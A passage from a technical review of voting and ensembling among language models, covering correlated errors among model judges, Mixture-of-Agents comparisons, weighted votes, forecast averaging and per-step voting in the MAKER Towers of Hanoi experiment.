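| Effective number of votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority of nine | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The 95% interval for the effective number of votes on MNLI is 2.07 to 2.31. Correlations between pairs of judges ranged from 0.161 to 0.603. Five judges provided 1.96 effective votes on average, so the other four added only about 0.2. On MNLI, the panel's lead over its best member, Qwen3-32B, is too small to be meaningful, and on the other three datasets the best judge was clearly more accurate than the panel. But someone choosing a judge in advance would not know which was best and could pick a worse one.

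Kohli tried weighting the votes based on each judge's accuracy, and also tried a standard method that estimates accuracy from the pattern of agreement among judges. At best, these methods closed only 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges.

All nine judges chose the same label on 319 MNLI items and were right on 290 of them, or 90.9%. If judges this accurate made errors independently, a unanimous answer would almost never be wrong. Every judge was wrong on 51 items, compared with less than one expected under independence. On 29 of these they all chose the same wrong label, and on the other 22 they were split between the two wrong labels.

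### What counts as an error

An answer counts as wrong here if it differs from the most common human label, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. Suppose the first sentence is "A man is playing guitar on a stage" and the second is "A man is giving a concert". Of 100 people, 48 might say that the first implies the second, and 45 that it neither implies nor contradicts it. If nine models all give the second answer, they count as nine simultaneous errors, although nearly half the annotators agree with them. The 72.0% therefore measures agreement with the most common human label, and part of the gap to 94% may be a difference in interpretation that all the models share.

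Two checks suggest that ambiguity is not the main cause of the correlation. On the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. On RewardBench, whose reference answers don't depend on a vote among annotators, it had 1.99, the fewest on any dataset. The low number of effective votes is therefore well supported, but the 22-point gap on MNLI is harder to interpret.

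Kohli also compared the judges with people by drawing ten human labels at random for each item. The ten labels amounted to between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, which corresponds to an average error correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16, much lower than the correlation among the judges' errors. Like repeated samples from one model, the human labels are independent once the item is fixed, so their errors correlate only because some items are more ambiguous than others.

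According to Kohli, difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explains just 6.8% of the MNLI gap, or 13.5% when the items are divided more finely. An item that is obvious to people but that most models get wrong counts as easy, so the analysis attributes the resulting errors to dependence between the judges. The finding shows that human disagreement is a poor guide to where models fail, but not how much of the correlation comes from items that models find difficult.

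Asking the judges for written reasoning raised the average correlation between them from 0.391 to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Reasoning gives repeated samples of one model more chances to diverge, but it apparently led these different models towards the same conclusions.

### Questions that every model gets wrong

The all-wrong rate limits how accurate any method that chooses among a panel's answers can be. Josef Chen measured this rate with up to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The mathematics results cover all 67 models, the programming results cover 18, and the first GPQA row covers 52.

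| Test | Questions all models missed | All-wrong rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% | 3.0% to 8.1% |
| MATH-Hard (the hardest level of MATH) | 13 of 298 | 4.4% | 2.3% to 7.3% |
| Contest programming | 5 of 63 | 7.9% | 2.6% to 17.6% |
| GPQA Diamond, multiple choice | 0 of 130 | 0% | up to 3% |
| GPQA Diamond, free response | 10 of 79 | 12.7% | 6.2% to 22.0% |

On MATH-500, the Gaussian model described earlier uses the average correlation between pairs of language models to predict that all of them will be wrong on 2.1% of questions. The observed rate is about 2.5 times as high, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 3.4. Giving each pair its own correlation raises the prediction only to 2.3%. The ratio of the observed rate to the predicted rate is 1 for two language models and grows with the size of the panel, as the common-shock model predicts.

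The ratio depends heavily on how it is calculated. An earlier version of the analysis used the ordinary correlation between errors (0.53) instead of the correlation between hidden scores (0.78), which the model requires, and this gave a ratio of 32. For MATH-Hard the ratio is 8.3, mainly because lower correlations reduce the prediction. With the MATH-500 correlation, it would be 3.3.

The 17 MATH-500 problems may not all be beyond the models. The best of the 67 scored 83.6% on these 330 problems, but R1 scored 97.3% on the full set of 500. That leaves only 13 or 14 wrong answers, so R1 must have solved some of the 17 if the grading was comparable. A grading program that rejects a validly written answer, or a limit on answer length, would make every model fail on the same problem without any shared mistake in mathematics. Chen corrected one such grading fault, which had lowered one model's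 accuracy by 26 points, and acknowledges that grading remains sensitive to how answers are extracted. The all-wrong rate is still a limit for anyone using this setup, but it may overstate how often the models fail together at mathematics.

For the two GPQA rows, Chen asked the same 79 questions with and without the answer options. Without the options, the number of questions that every model got wrong rose from practically zero to ten, and average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%. The subject matter was the same, so the format must account for the change.

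Lucky guesses are the most likely reason. If 50 models guess at random among four options, the chance that all of them miss is less than one in a million, so at least one will almost certainly pick the correct answer even if none knows it. The near-zero rate in multiple-choice form is therefore weak evidence of what voting can achieve. The free-response figure has weaknesses too, because it depends on ten questions, a panel of five language models graded the answers, and some questions may be unclear without their options.

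Every model in a panel can get the same question wrong even when it is multiple choice. On 200 questions from MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, there were six that all 15 models in a smaller panel got wrong, or 3.0% (1.1% to 6.4%).

### Why the errors coincide

Models miss the same questions because some questions are hard for all of them, which can happen even when the models have no link to each other. The students in the 1986 experiment shared no training material beyond textbooks and courses, yet their programs failed together about ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. But difficulty alone doesn't explain why models choose the same wrong answer, or why their errors correlate more than people's do.

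Attractive wrong options explain more of the agreement. Kim and colleagues compared the agreement rate with the rate expected if models chose randomly among the wrong options, but models usually pick one wrong option more often than the others. If 70% of mistaken models choose one wrong option, 20% another and 10% the third, two mistaken models agree 54% of the time even when they choose independently, which is close to the 60% agreement on Helm.

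A model can prefer some answer options over others even without seeing the question. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) took nine reading questions, removed the passages they referred to, and asked GPT-4o each one 1,200 times with the options in random order. On three of the questions, it chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. It still had strong preferences when Bradley also removed the question and left only the options.

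A preference for certain answer letters can also look like a shared error. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together, beyond what overall skill explains. The largest pattern was a preference for particular letters, and it depended on a single small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Without that model, little structure remained. Some of what looks like a shared gap in knowledge on multiple-choice tests may therefore come from the format.

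Shared training data is the most common explanation and the hardest to test, because most companies don't publish their data. The indirect evidence is mixed. Models from the same company make more similar errors, but usually only slightly. In Chen's 15-model panel, the average correlation on a mix of easier tests was 0.53 within a company and 0.46 between companies. On MMLU-Pro, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38. Kohli's three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each company reduced the panel from 2.18 effective votes to 1.93. These results could arise because all the companies train on much the same text, or on one another's outputs, but also because some questions are hard for every model.

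Models may also appear to share a mistake because the answer key is wrong. Bradley examined the answers of 37 models to MMLU-Pro, which has over 12,000 questions, and found 160 that every model got wrong. On seven questions, 36 or 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer. For six of those seven, the key was mistaken or more than one option was correct. These were the most extreme cases, and Bradley considers them exceptional. Still, the key is worth checking when almost every capable model gives the same "wrong" answer.

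Faulty answer keys raise the measured error correlation more when models are more accurate. Suppose 1% of questions have a wrong key, both models are marked wrong on those questions, and their errors are otherwise independent. The error correlation is 0.04 if each model errs on 19% of the remaining questions, and 0.50 if each errs on 1%. Some of the extra agreement between accurate models may therefore come from mistakes in the answer keys.

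Faulty answer keys can't explain all the errors that models share. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) found that models' errors had a correlation of 0.28 on simple factual statements with almost no labelling mistakes, compared with 0.24 on their noisiest dataset. They also counted shared errors that can be detected without a key, such as when two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. On three other datasets, 8% to 37% of the statements that two models both accepted were false, and these contradictions alone are enough to show that at least 2% to 11% were false.

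### Predicting which models will fail together

Gorbett and colleagues separate shared error into two parts. If two models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors have correlation $r$, both accept a given false claim with probability

$$p_1p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Making models more accurate can reduce their shared errors more than making them less similar. Two models that each accept 20% of false claims would both accept 4% of them if their errors were independent, and 8.8% if the correlation $r$ between their errors were 0.3. Halving the correlation would lower the 8.8% to 6.4%, while halving both error rates instead would lower it to 3.7%.

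Gorbett and colleagues studied pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models, mostly with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activations instead of its text. The average error correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different model families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But both models in a pair accepted 8.9% of false claims across families and 9.8% within them, and this small difference reversed with another type of probe. Whether two models come from different families is therefore a weak guide to whether they will catch each other's mistakes.

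The models' writing may be a better guide to which models make the same mistakes. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well two models' answers compress together. Two texts share structure if a compression program can use patterns in one to shorten the other. To remove the effects of length and of which characters occur, they compared the result with compression of the same texts in scrambled order.

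They then checked which pairs of models gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. On all ten, pairs whose writing differed more in structure shared fewer wrong answers, after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The average partial correlation was a modest −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), and it was only about half as strong when they used better measures of meaning.

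Choosing panels of models with more diverse writing slightly reduced errors. Tieman and Markou ranked all 501,942 possible panels of five by the diversity of their writing and compared the top 200 with other panels of similar accuracy. With a majority vote, the diverse panels gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, about 10% fewer than the 12.7 from the other panels. Tieman and Markou suspect that the gain is small partly because developers use similar data and methods and may train models on one another's outputs, which leaves little diversity to choose from.

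## Panels of different models compared with the best single model

Different models share many mistakes, so a vote among them removes only some of their errors. Whether voting counts as an improvement depends on the baseline. Researchers can compare a panel with its average member, which is the expected result of picking a model at random, with its best member, which is much cheaper to run, or with several samples from the best member, which cost about as much as the panel. Many panels are more accurate than their average member but less accurate than their best one.

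### How two weaker models outvote a stronger one

Suppose that model A is right on 85 out of 100 yes-or-no questions, and models B and C on 70 each. A majority vote differs from A's answer only when B and C both disagree with A. Suppose also that B and C are closely related so that, whether or not A is right, they are both right on 60% of questions, both wrong on 20% and split on the other 20%.

Of the 85 questions that A gets right, B and C are both wrong on 17 and outvote it. Of the 15 that A gets wrong, B and C are both right on 9. The vote is therefore right on 85 − 17 + 9 = 77 questions, compared with 75 for the average member and 85 for A alone.

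If B and C made their errors independently, they would both be wrong on only 9% of questions and both right on 49%. They would overrule A's correct answers on about 7.7 questions and correct its wrong ones on about 7.4, so the vote would score 84.7%, almost the same as A's score. Correlation between the weaker models' errors therefore causes nearly all of the loss.

### Mixture-of-Agents and Self-MoA

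Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) made a well-known case for mixing models in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*. Six open-weight models each answered a request. Each model then read all six answers and wrote a new one, and a final model combined the new answers into one reply. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 everyday instructions, a GPT-4-based grader preferred these replies to those of a reference GPT-4 model 65.1% of the time, after a correction for length. GPT-4o, then the top model on that test, scored 57.5%.

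Wang and colleagues also checked whether the variety of models mattered. In a shorter version with one round of drafts, drafts from six models led to a score of 61.3%, and six drafts from one model led to 56.7%. They do not name the single model, but they also report 56.7% with Qwen1.5-110B-Chat as the source of the drafts. With WizardLM as the source, the score was 63.8%, higher than with six models, so the result apparently depended on which model they repeated.

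*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared a six-model mixture with Self-MoA, which uses the same number of drafts but takes them all from one strong model. The mixture scored 59.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0. This was higher than the score for single answers from its best member, WizardLM (53.1%), and the average for single answers from all six models (37%), but lower than the score for Self-MoA with WizardLM's drafts (65.7%).

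They then used three small models with different strengths to test 13 mixtures of six drafts each. The benchmarks were a corrected version of MMLU, CRUX (predicting the inputs and outputs of short Python functions) and MATH.

| | MMLU | CRUX | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer from the best model for the test | 66.2% | 49.5% | 69.6% |
| Best of the 13 mixtures | 68.9% | 47.0% | 67.6% |
| Six drafts from the best model, same combining model | 69.0% | 50.8% | 68.4% |
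| Six drafts from the best model, which also combines them | 69.0% | 52.6% | 69.8% |

On CRUX and MATH, every mixture was less accurate than a single answer from the best model. This was partly because the model that combined the drafts was a general-purpose one, which was weaker on both benchmarks. Even when it combined six drafts from the mathematics model, the result was less accurate than a single answer taken directly from the mathematics model.

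Self-MoA had an advantage because it used the model already known to be best for each test. When Li and colleagues pooled the three tests into one, so that each model was strongest on part of it, two mixtures beat Self-MoA, but by only 0.17 and 0.35 points. After more than 200 experiments, they concluded that the result depends more on the average quality of the drafts than on their variety. The same trade-off between quality and variety appears in votes among newer models, although the models in these experiments are now old and their drafts were combined into one text rather than put to a vote.

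### Votes among unequal and equal models

Chen tested all 455 possible panels of three from a pool of 15 models, which ranged from Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro down to cheap models such as GPT-5-nano. On average, the majority vote was less accurate than the panel's best member, by 10 points on MMLU-Pro and by 2 points on a mix of easier tests. Few people would choose a panel at random from a pool of such uneven ability, so these averages are mainly evidence against adding models just because they are different. Panels with less correlated errors did somewhat better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

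The result changes when the members are about equally good. Chen took six models with accuracies between 74% and 86.5% and compared panels of three different models with three samples from the best one. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between repeated samples. The formula for the effective number of votes therefore gives about 1.6 votes for the mixed panel and about 1.2 for the repeated samples. The mixed panel was 2.7 points more accurate on average, and its lead ranged from 1.0 to 5.0 points over 60 ways of dividing up the samples. On MATH-500, where the models' errors were more correlated, the lead was 2.0 points and not statistically significant.

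This fits the Self-MoA results. Variety among the models raises the score by a few points, but a gap in quality between them can easily lower it by more.

### Two tests with larger panels

A majority vote among 15 models correctly answered 84.3% of the 305 Colombian law questions mentioned earlier, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, correctly answered 90.5%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* concludes that majority voting does not help. But the vote scored almost 10 points above the models' average of 74.6%, and only four models beat the vote.

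The panel was badly composed for a vote because its eight weakest models, which averaged 67% accuracy, made up a majority of the 15. Still, if all the models had erred independently, even this panel would have been right about 98% of the time, so shared errors explain most of the shortfall. A mixed panel is most useful when its weaker models are specialists that can correct the stronger ones on their own subjects. The weaker models here were rarely specialists, since the ranking was much the same in all ten areas of law.

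*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) tested 17 models, including five versions of Qwen2.5-VL, on questions about pictures. The models came from eight families. On the general questions in VQAv2, the correlation between models' scores was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families.

| | VQAv2 | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average member | 78.7% | 72.5% | 57.6% |
| Best single model | 86.29% | 82.88% | 64.25% |
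| Majority vote | 86.25% | 85.67% | 63.72% |
| Vote weighted by accuracy | 86.70% | 85.87% | 64.02% |
| Vote weighted by accuracy and family | 86.87% | 86.07% | 64.33% |
| Coverage | 95.06% | 94.18% | 83.39% |
| Questions on which the best model was right but outvoted | 2.5% | 1.5% | 6.5% |

The plain vote beat the average member by 6 to 13 points on all three tests, but it beat the best model only on TextVQA. On VQAv2, the accuracy-weighted vote lost about 2.0 points on questions where the panel outvoted the best model's correct answer, and gained about 2.2 where the panel corrected a wrong one. Bugaud attributes the losses to related models repeating one another's errors. That is probably part of the cause, but one family's five votes out of 17 are not a majority, so models from other families must often have made the same mistake or split their votes among different answers.

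### Weighting votes by accuracy and family

The fifth row of the table comes from a method that corrects for both unequal ability and relatedness. Each model $m$ votes with the weight

$$\frac{w_m\, q_F}{|F|^{0.4}}$$

Here $w_m$ is the log-odds of the model's accuracy, $q_F$ is the accuracy of the best model in its family, and $|F|$ is the number of models from that family in the panel. Five equally accurate models from the same family together count as about 2.6 votes. The exponent is a compromise between 0, which would give all five their full weight, and 1, which would make them share a single vote.

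Compared with weighting by accuracy alone, the method gained 0.17 points on VQAv2, 0.21 on TextVQA and 0.31 on GQA. The gains are statistically significant but small, and the GQA gain only brings the panel level with its best member. Giving each family one vote did worse than accuracy weighting on two of the three tests, because a poor family then counts for nearly as much as a good one. The largest gains came from a classifier trained to score the candidate answers, using features such as how many families support each one. It reached 66.47% on GQA, 2.2 points above the best model. Both methods need questions with known answers, either to measure the models' accuracy or to train the classifier.

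### Choosing panel members that complement one another

Turkmen and colleagues choose the panel's members more carefully instead of adjusting their weights. They start with the most accurate model, and at each step add the one whose answers provide the most information about the correct answer, given the answers of the models already chosen. They then use a table built from labelled questions to find the more likely verdict for each pattern of answers.

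On medical questions converted to yes-or-no form, this method chose GPT-5-chat, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Panels of five chosen this way were wrong 16.3% of the time on average, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models, four of which came from OpenAI. GPT-5-chat, the best single model, was wrong about 16.9% of the time, so choosing a panel by accuracy alone gave no improvement. Panels chosen by this method lowered its error rate by about half a percentage point but required five times as many calls.

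A method that penalised overlap between the models' answers more heavily did worse, because it included models with accuracies of 66% and 67%. Using all twelve models also raised the error. Twelve yes-or-no answers can form 4,096 patterns, and about 6,700 labelled questions are too few to learn the right verdict for each pattern.

Tieman and Markou chose panels of five models whose writing was diverse, and the selection itself needed no labelled answers. These panels gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than other panels of similar ability, and slightly more correct ones (72.4 per 100 questions compared with 71.6). A panel gave no answer unless one had at least three of the five votes. Because the comparison was with other panels, it doesn't show whether the best member alone would have done better. When Tieman and Markou required four votes out of five, the diverse panels abstained more often,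 and were no more accurate when they did answer.

### Averages of numerical forecasts

Panels of forecasters give numbers, which one can average instead of counting votes. If model $i$ gives an event the probability $p_i$, and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, its squared error is $(p_i - y)^2$. The average of this error over many questions is called the Brier score, and lower is better. For the mean forecast $\bar{p}$ of $n$ models,

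$$(\bar{p}-y)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i-y)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i-\bar{p})^2$$

The last term can't be negative, so by this measure the mean is never worse than the average member. Suppose three models give 90%, 60% and 60% to an event that happens. Their squared errors are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.16, which average 0.11. The mean forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.09, which is lower than the average but much higher than the best model's. A majority vote, however, can be worse than its average member.

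Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, describes an earlier study by Schoenegger and colleagues in which 12 models forecast the answers to 31 questions from a live tournament. The median of their forecasts was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 human forecasters. With only 31 questions, the study could have missed a real difference. The models could not have seen the outcomes in training, because the events had not yet happened.

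Douven's own test had 15 models and 94 questions from the prediction market Manifold, all resolved after the models' training data ended. The mean forecast had a Brier score of 0.313 and the median 0.343, both worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. The models could not search the web, and many were apparently confident and wrong about the same questions, which averaging doesn't correct.

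A logistic regression that learned a weight for each model from 160 older questions had a Brier score of 0.241, better than any single model. Nine of the 15 weights were negative, so a higher forecast from those models lowered the combined forecast. The weights were more closely related to the independence of a model's errors than to its accuracy. This is some evidence that the differences between models contain useful information, but the improvement over always answering 50% is tiny. The regression also beat the plain mean on only 46 of the 94 questions, so its better score came from large gains on a minority of them. On a partly overlapping set of 208 questions, the market's price in August 2025, when the newest models' training data ended, had about half the Brier score of the models' mean.

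### Knowing the best model beforehand

A user can choose the best model over a panel only if they know which model is best. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls the best single model an unfair baseline for tasks without an answer key, such as labelling new data. It estimates each model's accuracy from how often the models agree, and uses these estimates to weight the votes.

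In the example of models A, B and C, we can estimate each model's accuracy from how often the models agree, without any labelled answers. If their errors are independent, A agrees with B and with C on 64% of questions each, and B agrees with C on 58%. For yes-or-no questions, twice the agreement rate minus one equals $(2x_i-1)(2x_j-1)$, where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the two models' accuracies. The three agreement rates therefore give three equations for the three unknown accuracies, and the solution is 85% for A and 70% for both B and C.

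The weights come from the estimated accuracies. With $K$ options and evenly spread, independent errors, Ai and colleagues prove that the best weight for a model of accuracy $x$ is

$$\log\frac{(K-1)\,x}{1-x}$$

For yes-or-no questions this is the log-odds weight described earlier, and a model that is 90% accurate should outweigh two that are 70% accurate. With four options, the weights are 3.30 for the strong model and 1.95 for each weaker one, so the two weaker models should outweigh the strong one if they agree, because two independent models would rarely pick the same wrong option out of three. On the Colombian law questions, however, the models that erred usually picked the same wrong option.

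| Four models from different families | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (which reply people prefer) | 72.21% | 73.66% | 73.14% |
| MMLU | 89.32% | 90.37% | 91.02% |
| ARMMAN (who will leave a maternal health programme) | 85.24% | 85.78% | 85.32% |

The weighted vote beat the plain vote in 47 of 48 combinations of models and datasets. In the table, it beat the best single model on two of the three datasets, by about half a point each.

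Correlated errors can make this kind of estimate badly wrong. In the version of the example where B and C are related, they agree on 80% of questions instead of 58%. The same equations then give estimates of 68% for A and 89% each for B and C, so the method would give the most weight to the two worst models. With Kohli's nine judges, an older method of this kind scored 70.7% on the main dataset, slightly below the 72.0% for a plain vote.

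The safer course is to label some questions. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) advises researchers to drop only clearly bad models, since a weak one may still be good on part of the data, and then to compare the best model with the combined answer on a validation set. If combining doesn't help, they can use the single model. But small differences take many labels to detect. If one model is 2 percentage points more accurate than another, and exactly one of them is right on 15% of questions, it takes about 1,400 labelled questions for the difference to be statistically significant.

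On some tasks, a panel and the best single model score about the same. In *SLMJury* (2026), small models judged whether given answers were correct. The ten possible three-model juries drawn from the top five judges scored between 88.82% and 89.61%, while Phi-4 alone scored 89.55% at a third of the cost. The best jury, picked after the results were known, led by only 0.06 percentage points.

Rankings from earlier tests are an uncertain substitute for labels. On Colombian law, the models ranked almost the same on multiple-choice questions as on written answers (correlation 0.94). In Douven's forecasts, many of the original questions had resolved before the newer models' training ended, and the correlation between the rankings on the original set and the clean set was only 0.53. On the clean set, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from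 fourteenth to sixth.

Choosing the best model for each question separately is harder still. In Chen's pool of 15 models, a perfect choice would have beaten the best single model by 4.4 points on the easier tests and by 12.0 on MMLU-Pro. None of the four routers tried on the easier tests achieved a clear gain. One router, GPT-5-mini, received each question with a summary of every model's strengths and picked the model with the best overall score every time.

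## Voting at every step of a long task

Most of the votes described so far choose one answer to one question. Agents increasingly work through tasks with many steps, where each step starts from the result of the one before. Voting on finished attempts helps little if every attempt contains an error, but a system can also vote after each step and pass only the winning result to the next. This is the closest language models come to von Neumann's circuits, which also use redundancy to correct errors before they spread through the computation.

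### How small error rates ruin long chains

If each step succeeds with probability $a$, errors at different steps are independent, and a single error makes the whole task fail, then a task of $s$ steps succeeds with probability $a^s$. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) calculate this for a model that gets 99% of steps right. It completes a 10-step task 90.4% of the time, a 100-step task 36.6% of the time and a 1,000-step task 0.004% of the time. A 90% chance of completing a million steps would require an error rate of about one in ten million.

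Real tasks are often more forgiving than this formula suggests, since an agent can sometimes notice a mistake and undo it. Even so, *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that are reliable on short tasks and fail almost every time on long ones. Better models can complete longer tasks, because halving the error rate per step doubles the number of steps an agent can complete with the same chance of success. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) cites measurements by the evaluation organisation METR showing that the length of task advanced agents can complete doubled roughly every seven months, and lately about every four. In theory, voting at each step can increase this length far more quickly.

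### The ahead-by-k rule

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues at the technology company Cognizant built MAKER, the best-known system of this kind, and described it in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). MAKER gives each step to a fresh model call, which receives the instructions and the current state but not the earlier reasoning. It draws samples for each step until one answer has $k$ more votes than any other, and that answer becomes the starting point for the next step. If a reply is too long or in the wrong format, MAKER discards it and draws another.

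To see how reliable this is, suppose that a sample is right with probability $p$ and that all wrong samples agree, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the correct answer $k$ ahead. If it contains $j$ wrong votes, it contains $j+k$ right ones, and its probability is $p^{j+k}(1-p)^j$. Swapping every vote gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer $k$ ahead, with probability $p^j(1-p)^{j+k}$. The first sequence is $\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^k$ times as likely as the second, whatever $j$ is. The odds that the vote is right are therefore the odds that one sample is right, raised to the power $k$. Written as a probability, the success rate of a step is

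$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

and a task of $s$ equal steps succeeds with this probability raised to the power $s$.

A model that is right 99% of the time has odds of 99 to 1 of being right at each step. Requiring a lead of three votes raises those odds to 970,299 to 1. Over a task of 1,048,575 steps, that still means about 1.08 errors on average and a 34% chance of having none. With a lead of four, the odds are about 96 million to 1, and the task succeeds 99% of the time. Each extra vote of lead divides the error rate by 99 but adds only about one sample per step.

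For a chance $t$ of completing the whole task, the lead has to be about

$$k \approx \frac{\ln s - \ln\ln(1/t)}{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

rounded up. It grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The next table gives the lead needed for a 90% chance of success on a task of about a thousand steps and on one of about a million. The last column is the average number of votes per step on the longer task, which is close to $k/(2p-1)$.

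| Accuracy of one sample | Lead for 1,023 steps | Lead for 1,048,575 steps | Votes per step on the longer task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 99% | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 23 | 40 | 200 |

In general, no other sampling method would do much better than voting at each step. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, study tasks in which a wrong step can't be undone and leaves no later sign that anything is wrong. They prove that the number of model calls for $n$ steps must grow as $n\log(n/\delta)/\gamma^2$, where $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of failure and $\gamma$ is the margin at each step, and that voting within each step achieves this rate. A perfect check after each step would remove the logarithm, because one could just resample until the check passed.

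The steps have to be small because two samples count as the same vote only if they match completely. If one call covers 100 steps at 99% accuracy each, 63% of samples contain an error, and most of these count as votes for neither the correct sequence nor the most common wrong one. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, if $k$ stays the same, calls of 100 steps raise the total cost by a factor of 2.7, and calls of 1,000 steps by a factor of about 23,000. Small steps can also help without a vote. In a test by Zhao and colleagues on chains of MATH problems, GPT-6 Astra was more reliable when it worked step by step than when it handled the whole chain in one call, although the single call needed much less input.

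### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $D$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^D-1$ moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. Reasoning models of 2025 that tried to write the whole solution in one reply usually managed up to five or six disks (at most 63 moves) and failed almost completely with more.

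Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues estimated the error rates of several models on random steps. The rates hardly changed as they added disks, and small models without long reasoning did about as well as some reasoning models. They chose gpt-4.1-mini, which had the lowest projected cost of the proprietary models, and required a lead of three votes, aiming for a 95% chance of success. By the formula, a three-vote lead achieves this if the error rate per step is below about 0.36%. Replies of ordinary length were wrong about 0.1% of the time.

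The run made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. After the third vote, the number of undecided steps fell exponentially, so nearly all the cost came from the first three samples of each step. A simpler rule, which accepts the first answer to receive three votes, would have given the same solution.

### Errors that fell on the same steps

The formula assumes that every step is equally hard, and Meyerson and colleagues looked for evidence that some are harder than others. They ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 random steps, and no step went wrong both times. This rules out the worst case, in which a fixed set of steps causes nearly all the errors, but not rarer problems. If one step in 10,000 were hard, the two runs could easily have missed it, and the full task would contain about a hundred such steps.

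The full run gave a better test. If all steps had been equally difficult, the first two votes would both have been wrong on one or two steps at most. The actual number was much higher when Meyerson and colleagues counted long replies and used a program to repair badly formatted ones, and it fell when such replies were discarded. Replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, often because the model had misread the position early on. In one, it counted a covered disk as free to move, found three legal moves when, according to the instructions, there should have been only one, and repeated the same reasoning until it reached the 2,048-token limit. Long replies were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but they made errors more likely to coincide, which does more damage to a vote.

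Step 10,241 took 18 votes, far more than any other step. The correct move was to take disk 2 from the third peg and place it on disk 13. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but some samples read the third peg's list from the wrong end and moved disk 13 onto disk 14, which they took to be on top. These samples also wrote the resulting position in two ways, with disk 13 at the start or the end of the list. MAKER treats two replies as equal only if both the move and the new position match, so the votes for this wrong move split between two candidates.

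The correct reply led by three after 18 votes split among three candidates, so it had 8, 9 or 10 votes. The wrong move had the other 8 to 10, and a vote on the move alone might have chosen it. Further samples increased the correct reply's lead, so it was probably the most common answer. But if the proportions in the 18 votes are close to the true ones, a vote requiring a lead of three would get this step wrong about a quarter of the time. One such step would lower the chance of an error-free run from the intended 95% to not much more than 70%.

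Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt for each sample, the remedy described earlier for faults in a shared prompt.

### What the puzzle supplied

Every prompt contained a rule that determines each move from the previous one, so the model did not have to work out how to solve the puzzle. If the last move did not involve the smallest disk, the model was to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it was to make the only legal move that did not involve the smallest disk. A short program could apply this rule without errors. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to test whether models can carry out a known plan, separately from whether they can find one.

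The puzzle also divides into steps of equal size, and a few dozen numbers contain everything the next call needs. Each step has exactly one correct answer in a fixed format, so ordinary code can count the votes without mistakes. The correct answers are easy to compute, which made it possible to measure the error rate and choose $k$ before paying for a million steps. A user whose task lacks these features would have to find the steps, decide when two answers agree and guess the error rate, and could get any of these wrong.

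A smaller experiment in the same paper has the model do more of the decomposition. Some agents propose ways of splitting a multiplication problem into two simpler ones, others vote on the proposals, and the process repeats up to a fixed depth. With enough votes, gpt-4.1-mini solved every multiplication of two five-digit numbers in the test and 95% of those with six digits. This suggests that models can do some of the decomposition themselves, but long multiplication has a standard method and one exact answer, so the result may not extend to tasks that lack these.

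### Hard steps in Checkers Jumping

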